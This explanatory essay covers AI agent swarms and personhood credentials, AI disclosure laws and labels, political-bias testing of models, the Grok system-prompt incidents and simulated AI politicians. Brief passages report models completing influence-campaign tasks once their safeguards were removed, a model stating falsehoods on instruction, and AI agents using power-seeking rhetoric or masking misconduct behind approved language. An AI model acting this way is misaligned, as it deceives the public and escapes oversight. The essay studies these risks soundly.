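One resident can run twenty cheap AI agents at once, each with its own account on the city's forum. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*, in which one operator uses many identities to gain influence over a system that treats each identity as a separate participant. People use the same method to create fake crowds on social media and submit false comments to government agencies. Websites can ask users to prove that they are human, and the law can require machines to identify themselves.

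### How a personhood credential works

The usual ways of checking that a user is human no longer work well. AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. They can also fake a selfie with a driving licence, and a genuine one reveals the user's identity to the website. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, without revealing who that person is. It relies on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

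Suppose the city's forum wants to give each resident one account. In a common design, the process has five steps:

1. A resident applies to an issuer, such as the tax office. The issuer checks that she is a real person, perhaps from her passport, and that it has never given her a credential before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, s. The issuer adds a digital signature to the number without seeing it.
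3. When she joins the forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym, F(s, forum). The function F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out s from the pseudonym.
4. Her phone sends the pseudonym with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a recognised issuer signed the secret behind the pseudonym.
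5. The forum opens an account if it has not seen this pseudonym before.

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum rejects it. The forum can also enforce a ban, because she cannot return under a new pseudonym. On a dating site, the function gives a different pseudonym, so the two sites cannot use the credential to discover that they share a user, even if they compare records with the issuer.

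Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. A person could then open up to five accounts on a site that accepted five issuers. They accept the extra accounts because a single issuer would have too much power, and five accounts are still far fewer than 10,000.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

Most platforms currently ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports their prices for the year to July 2025.

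Nobody publishes a reliable price for a personhood credential, but one early case gives a rough idea. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises and gives them a credential called a World ID. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. The company replied that sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not the scans themselves. Biometric Update, a trade publication, wrote that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

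If an operator wants N accounts, each check costs p, and a site allows a accounts per check, the total is (N/a) × p.

| Check | Price of each | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code, average for X | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Phone code, average in Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Credential, one account each | $30 | $300,000 |
| Credential, three accounts each | $30 | about $100,000 |
| Credential, no limit on accounts | $30 | $30 |

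When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts by phone code, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At those rates, an operator who had to pay for failed attempts would spend between $1,100 and $4,800 instead of $1,000.

The last row of the table shows why the limit on accounts per credential matters more than the credential itself. If one credential can verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to an AI. With a strict limit, the operator needs a new person for every account, including replacements. If moderators ban 1,000 accounts a month, replacing them costs $100 with phone codes but $30,000 with credentials.

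Buying 10,000 credentials at $30 each would cost $300,000, which would stop a lone enthusiast but not a government or a rich campaign. The $30 price is old and comes from a small market, so a buyer might pay much more, or much less once selling credentials became routine. The purchase would also involve thousands of sellers, any of whom might talk. If one in a thousand went to a journalist, that would be about ten people, though those who sold through a middleman might not know who the buyer was.

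### Sold credentials and people without documents

Strict identity rules have not prevented a trade in verified accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler that advertises its TikTok accounts as verified under China's real-name rules. An issuer can make credentials harder to rent out by requiring holders to prove periodically that they still control them. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend this for hijacked accounts. If holders had to return in person every month, a renter would need their cooperation each time, but many honest residents would not bother to renew.

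Some people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If 5% of a city's 500,000 residents lacked a credential, a forum that admitted only verified users would shut out 25,000 real people to keep out a swarm of 10,000 fake users.

It would be better to let everyone post without credentials and require them only where the number of people matters, such as in an online poll or in ranking popular posts. Residents without a phone or passport would need another way to take part in the poll, for instance at a library where staff could check them in person.

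### The power of issuers and the value of anonymity

An issuer can cheat by giving credentials to people who do not exist. A governing party that controlled the issuer could run a swarm of verified accounts at almost no cost. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits, but these may conflict with privacy. If 300,000 of the city's 500,000 residents had enrolled, 10,000 false credentials would not make the total look odd. Auditors would therefore have to trace a sample of credentials back to real people, but a well-designed issuer keeps as little information about them as possible.

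Issuers can also refuse to give people credentials. A hostile government might deny them to dissidents, whose posts other users might then dismiss as the work of bots. Multiple issuers help only if websites accept more than one and the government can't block the others.

The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". The greatest advantage of personhood credentials is that they protect such speech much better than a real-name rule. But they only prevent tracing through the credential itself. A website may still recognise a visitor by her browser, and people who do not understand the mathematics may keep quiet for fear of exposure. Credentials are good for free speech if the realistic alternative is a passport check on every forum, but they may deter some people from speaking if the alternative is no check at all.

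### World ID, European wallets and phone numbers

World is the largest attempt to put the idea into practice. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the iris pattern into a code and checks that the person has not verified before. The company says the Orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

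Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reports that the company counted more than 18 million people verified in this way by July 2026. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a national forum that required a World ID now would exclude almost everyone. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists partnerships with Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign, but also bans or regulatory action in places including Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea.

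World now offers easier checks based on the chip in an identity document or on a selfie (Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA*). The selfie is much weaker evidence, because AI can fake one and criminals already sell scanned documents with matching selfies. World's strongest proof still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

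Sam Altman co-founded World and runs OpenAI, which sells AI agents. OpenAI also employed several of the researchers who made the case for personhood credentials. In their paper, they acknowledge help from someone at World's development company and say the paper does not endorse World ID. The argument for credentials does not depend on who makes it, but Altman's two roles are a good reason not to let one company become the only issuer.

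The European Union is building on government identity instead. A 2024 regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that can prove a single fact about the holder, such as their age. Holders may use pseudonyms where the law does not require their legal identity. However, a wallet that lets someone create many pseudonyms on the same site does not stop a Sybil attack unless the site can tell that they all belong to one person, which the function F makes possible.

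Most platforms still rely on phone numbers to verify accounts. X requires a unique number from everyone who writes or rates Community Notes, partly to keep out fake contributors. The Cambridge researchers want governments to regulate SIM cards, because verification codes cost most where SIMs are expensive or buyers must show photo ID. Yet an operator can register a Facebook account in a country where codes are cheap and use it to discuss another country's election. Telegram and WhatsApp, by contrast, display the user's number, so a foreign one stands out. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns needed local numbers.

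### Who wrote the words and who sent the agent

Personhood credentials can limit how often each person counts, but they are almost useless for detecting AI-written text. A credential shows that a person opened an account, not that she wrote what appears on it. She can hand the account to an AI the next day, and Adler and colleagues admit that a website may struggle to notice. A campaign can also still give its script to willing people, while a disabled resident may use an AI to write every word of an opinion that is her own.

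Agents cannot get credentials of their own in the way people can, because they have no body to check and an operator can copy them at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are independent. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that an agent's identity has to come from the person or organisation behind it.

*Authenticated delegation* lets others check this connection. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a version that uses three signed digital records. The first identifies the principal, the second identifies the agent, and the third states what the principal has authorised the agent to do. A resident's agent might have permission to comment on the road charge until Friday, but not to pay bills or sign petitions. The council's website could verify the signatures before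 accepting the comment, and the resident could cancel the permission at any time.

A personhood credential could replace the resident's name in the first record. If she sent ten agents, the council would see the same pseudonym on all of them and count them as one participant. If they broke the rules, the council could suspend her right to send more. However, anyone who wanted to sue her over harm her agents caused would still need to know who she was.

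An agent can act for a tenants' association, but the association is not a person, so it would need a different kind of proof. The council could accept a signed record from the association and treat its agent as speaking for one organisation, however many members the association claimed.

Delegation does not show that an agent will behave well. The same agent can respond differently to the same message, and its owner can change its instructions after registering it. Delegation also puts pressure on people who would rather stay unverified, because once most honest users have linked their agents to a credential, others will suspect an agent without one.

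### Laws that require machines to identify themselves

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires companies that provide systems designed to interact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that this covers agents as well as chatbots. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a way that other software can detect.

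Users have duties too. Anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake in the course of professional activity must label it. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign might try to claim that exception by having a volunteer skim each post.

Much of the AI Act was delayed in 2026, but this article mostly was not.

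Lawmakers gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks to systems already on the market, according to the law firm Reed Smith. New systems have had to include them since August. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) set out guidelines on 20 July that would apply only after they were translated and formally adopted. By 5 November, the Commission had published the translations and described the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them. According to ComplianceHub, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

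American states have passed narrower laws:

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users of AI | Disclose AI interaction, mark output, label deepfakes and some text | National authorities, with large fines |
| California's bot law (2018) | People who use bots to deceive Californians about a purchase or an election | Disclose the bot | No penalty of its own, so prosecutors rely on general law against unfair business practices |
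| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law (2025) | Operators of AI companions | Remind users at the start and every three hours | State attorney general |

California's bot law has large gaps. It covers attempts to influence a vote in an election, so a swarm that pressed a council to drop the road charge would probably fall outside it. It also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or almost all, automated, so an operator who writes a few posts by hand could argue that the law does not apply. The state's 2026 law against using AI to fake human participation in public comments partly closes the first gap.

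All of these laws work best against companies that regulators can easily find and penalize. A foreign operator who runs an open model on his own computers can ignore them unless investigators track him down. Disclosure laws are therefore much more useful for commercial companions and customer-service agents than for covert swarms.

### What labels change

Labeling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

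Labelling headlines as AI-generated can make people doubt them without helping people tell true headlines from false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

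The strongest effect comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. These customers could hang up, whereas people in a survey experiment have to read the message. The studies also differ in date, technology and what they asked people to do, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that disclosure protects people mainly by letting them decline a conversation, and does little for those who stay.

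Labels also change how people read unlabelled posts. Suppose AI runs 300 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and a new law leads 200 of them to carry a label. AI then runs 100 of the 800 unlabelled accounts, or 12.5%, down from 30% before the law. But the operators of those 100 accounts were willing to break the law, and readers may trust the accounts more than before because they carry no label.

The forum could avoid this by labelling both verified people and declared agents, and marking everyone else as unknown. If a resident needs an AI to write her comments, "agent acting for a verified resident" would be a fairer label than "AI-generated", because her neighbours would know that a real person holds the opinion.

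## Who decides how agents behave in politics

The developer of an AI agent has usually decided how it will respond to political questions long before anyone asks one. If a resident asks whether to support a road charge, the agent may refuse to answer, set out both sides or recommend how to vote. The developer's choice among these responses also affects millions of other conversations. A label identifying the agent as an AI does not show the resident which political rules it follows.

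### Rules, training and instructions

Developers write down how a model should behave, train it to behave that way, and place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before each conversation. Under Anthropic's written rules, Claude should treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

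The system prompt on Anthropic's own site repeats these aims, but a business that builds a product on Claude can replace them with its own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A resident who asks a newspaper's chatbot about the charge may therefore get answers shaped by both the newspaper and Anthropic, without seeing the instructions of either. These instructions can also affect accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt tells it to state a falsehood that seems fairly harmless.

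A developer's choices also determine which of a model's abilities the public can use. In tests that Anthropic described in April 2026, its latest models refused nearly every task involved in autonomously running an influence campaign. When the company removed the safeguards, two of the models completed more than half of the tasks.

### How developers test for even-handedness

In the usual test, a model receives two requests that differ only in political side, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 of these pairs on 150 topics. An AI grader checked whether the model gave both sides similar depth and evidence, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

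Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. The small differences among the top models mean little, partly because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, and its refusal rate was 2.1%, down from 5.1%.

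A Claude model did the grading, which is a weakness because Claude was also one of the models being graded. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But two AI graders can agree because they miss the same problems. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

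OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

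OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes and computer code, so the estimate is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted. At that rate, a billion responses could include almost 100,000 that show signs of bias.

### What independent tests add

Outside researchers have found much more bias. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on matched topics such as gun control and gun rights. Another AI model compared the tone and framing of each pair of answers and looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. Leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistency. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed the religion's harms at length, but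 it declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. A reader who saw only one of these answers might not notice any bias.

The tests covered different models, but much of the gap between scores above 90% and scores below 50% probably comes from what each test counts as bias. Anthropic concedes that fewer models will pass as a test adds dimensions. For the lower scores, the judge gave each pair one of three grades and the researchers averaged them, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of the pairs were biased.

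A model can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. If it hedges every answer, its tone is consistent but its answers are unhelpful. If it enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants, it is helpful but may use manipulative language for both sides. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts to avoid both faults. Its consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness from 52% to 95%, higher than any leading model they tested. Developers could therefore remove much of this slant. However, the training rewarded answers that another AI model rated as balanced, so the result partly reflects that model's political judgement.

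Most paired tests vary the request but not the person making it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the user. The refusal rates of two Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology and race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age and education. Tests of American politics can also miss problems elsewhere. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, one Qwen model refused only one of the two versions of a question in 18% of cases, while a Mistral model never did.

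### Why full neutrality is impossible

Suppose 70% of residents oppose a £5 daily road charge, and nearly every study finds that such charges reduce traffic. An agent that gives both sides equal space makes the evidence look more divided than it is. An agent that divides the space according to public opinion favours whatever is already popular. One that follows the evidence will sound like a supporter of the charge, although no traffic study can show whether clearer roads are worth £5 a day. If the agent refuses to answer, a resident who knows little about the charge has to rely on what the campaigns tell her. The agent also has to choose a name for the policy, and "charge" and "tax" suggest different things.

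Paired tests have the same problem. Somebody has to decide that Obama and Reagan are counterparts, or that socialism and capitalism are. If the facts about two subjects differ, a fair answer about one may be harsher than a fair answer about the other.

Developers therefore try to approximate neutrality. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate about facts, to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to describe each side in terms its supporters would accept. OpenAI aims for objectivity by default but allows a one-sided answer if the user asks for one. These rules are sensible for the road charge, since an agent can report the traffic studies plainly and let the resident decide how much clearer roads matter. But someone still has to decide which questions have a consensus, and the two sides often disagree about that.

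### What one owner can change

Changes to Grok's instructions show how much power an owner has over an agent's political behavior. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk's company, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the line. After Grok's "white genocide" replies that May, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.

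In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public posts. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. It traced the posts to an update, live for about 16 hours, that had told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. By xAI's account, a few sentences of instructions changed what the public read without any change to the underlying model.

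Publishing the instructions helped outsiders see what had happened, but it does not reveal choices made in training. Good test results can also go out of date quickly. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average score of any leading model, and the later Grok 4.3 had the worst. Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know which version was tested, and to test again after every update.

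### The American order on "woke AI"

An elected government could set the rules instead, but it has a stake in most political arguments. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set political conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply the order. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning they give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

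Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts and the results of paired tests, and it can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) described how that department would carry out the memo.

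Much of this resembles ordinary quality control. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the word "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title, but that David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. The memo sets no minimum score for models, so officials have wide discretion over what counts as a violation. A later administration could use the same wording against different views.

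Enforcement may be weak. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The pressure can still affect people outside government if a developer sells the same model to everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness results as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The tests may be sound, but the timing suggests that a large customer can influence what developers measure.

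### Leaving the choice to users or the public

Users could choose their agents' politics. This would respect their freedom, and a socialist or a libertarian may reasonably want an agent that starts from her principles. However, many people never change the defaults, so the developer would still decide for them. An agent that mediates between residents or answers questions for the council serves people who disagree with each other, so no single user should choose its politics.

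Collective Constitutional AI describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals using the Polis platform. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias, for example over age or disability, and performed about as well on other tasks.

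The experiment showed that public input can shape a model's training, but it gave the public little power. The organisers kept statements that won support across opinion groups and so left out the most divisive ones, on which political neutrality is hardest. Anthropic also decided how to use the result, and later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

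Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents representing members of the public could advise on decisions that depend on information a company cannot release. The public would then have to trust the company that ran the agents, though outside reviewers would help. In April 2026, Anthropic said that three organisations were reviewing how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Reviewers have more influence if they can publish without permission and the company must answer them.

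### Loyalty to the user and duties to everyone else

Even-handedness is the wrong standard for an agent that acts for somebody. A tenants' association does not want its agent to argue the developer's case as well as its own. Such an agent could have a *duty of loyalty*, like the one the law imposes on lawyers and trustees, who must act for the benefit of the people they serve and may not secretly profit from their position. Lazar and Cuéllar's agent advocates would owe their users this duty. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its chief global affairs officer, so he now has a personal stake in what AI companies owe the public.

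A duty of loyalty would forbid an agent to favour firms that pay its maker. It could also conflict with a developer's political rules. Anthropic has trained Claude not to write rhetoric for political advertising or propaganda, yet in its 2026 election tests the company treats requests for campaign content as legitimate. Whether the tenants get help with a leaflet may depend on how Anthropic distinguishes campaign content from political advertising and propaganda.

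Loyalty can also harm other citizens. In the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, agents won more for the people they represented by being less cooperative. A perfectly loyal agent would therefore be uncooperative, and might send the council 200 pages if that improved its user's chances. The rules for lawyers offer a partial solution, since they allow a lawyer to argue one side but not to lie to the court. An agent could likewise choose which true facts to stress, but not invent evidence, pose as other residents or carry out unlawful orders. The council itself would have to limit the length of submissions, because an agent that kept its submission short while others did not would fail its user.

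Giving users what they want is also not always loyal. An agent that keeps telling a resident that everyone who supports the charge is a fool damages her cognitive autonomy, even though she may enjoy hearing it. OpenAI counts this kind of amplification as bias.

### Testing a constitution on simulated politicians

Duties like these are useful only if agents follow them under pressure. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small state with 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. They gave the agents traumatic pasts, fears and hidden agendas. The simulation ran for ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage and rumours of corruption in the ninth.

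The researchers gave some runs a minimal charter with weak enforcement and others a charter that told politicians to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for compromises. Software then scanned speeches, bills and news reports for language about seizing power, such as calls to ban the opposition from a debate, and weighted each case by severity.

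| Rules | Power-seeking score | Policies passed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Stronger charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Stronger charter, mediator | 0.45 | 9 | 0.49 |

The stronger charter halved the score, and adding a mediator halved it again. This is weaker evidence for constitutions than it appears, because the charter worked by putting its principles into the politicians' prompts, and language models tend to follow their prompts. The score also measures what agents say, so an agent that learned to talk about public welfare while diverting the water would still get a good score.

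Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that their score is a rough proxy and that they ran each set of rules only a few times. They planned to compare electoral systems, but they report results only from first-past-the-post elections. They report no run that combined the mediator with the minimal charter, so the effect of the mediator alone is unknown. A better test would let agents secretly break the charter for a reward and count how often they did.

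### Whether models represent civic roles

A charter in a prompt may also fail if the model poorly understands the roles the charter describes. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) argues that language models lack a built-in sense of how democratic institutions work. It argues that to understand public action, a model must represent a person's role, the responsibilities attached to that role, its relationships with other roles, and the purpose of the institution. After a fight at school, for example, a pupil, a teacher and a head teacher may all ask what to do. A model that ignores their roles might give all three general advice, although only the head teacher has to decide on a punishment under the school's rules.

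To test the idea, the researchers asked three models to respond to everyday situations as a "communal" person and then as an "independent" one, and found the direction in which each model's internal activity differed between the two. They then gave each model new situations without either word and measured which way its activity leaned. A score near 1 means communal and a score near 0 means independent.

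Llama 2 scored 0.707 on a scale from dishonest to honest, but −0.047 on a similar scale for civic role. Llama 3's honesty score was higher, at 0.905, but its civic role score was almost the same, at −0.039. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained models for honesty and neglected civic life.

The comparison is less striking than it looks, because independence is not the opposite of citizenship in the way that dishonesty is the opposite of honesty. A resident who defies her neighbours at a public meeting is being a good citizen. The result also depends on the words chosen. Llama 2's score for responsibility was 0.673 when the alternative was "procedural" but 0.219 when it was "independent". The situations, such as a child falling over in a park, did not involve public office. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers measured the models' internal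 activity, not what they said.

A model can pass tests of even-handedness by treating left and right identically, yet still give bad advice to a clerk who thinks she has a councillor's powers. Researchers could test whether an agent's advice fits the user's role by having a driver, a clerk and a councillor each ask it to cancel a road-charge fine. The agent should help the driver appeal, tell the clerk which grounds the rules allow, and warn the councillor not to interfere in the case.
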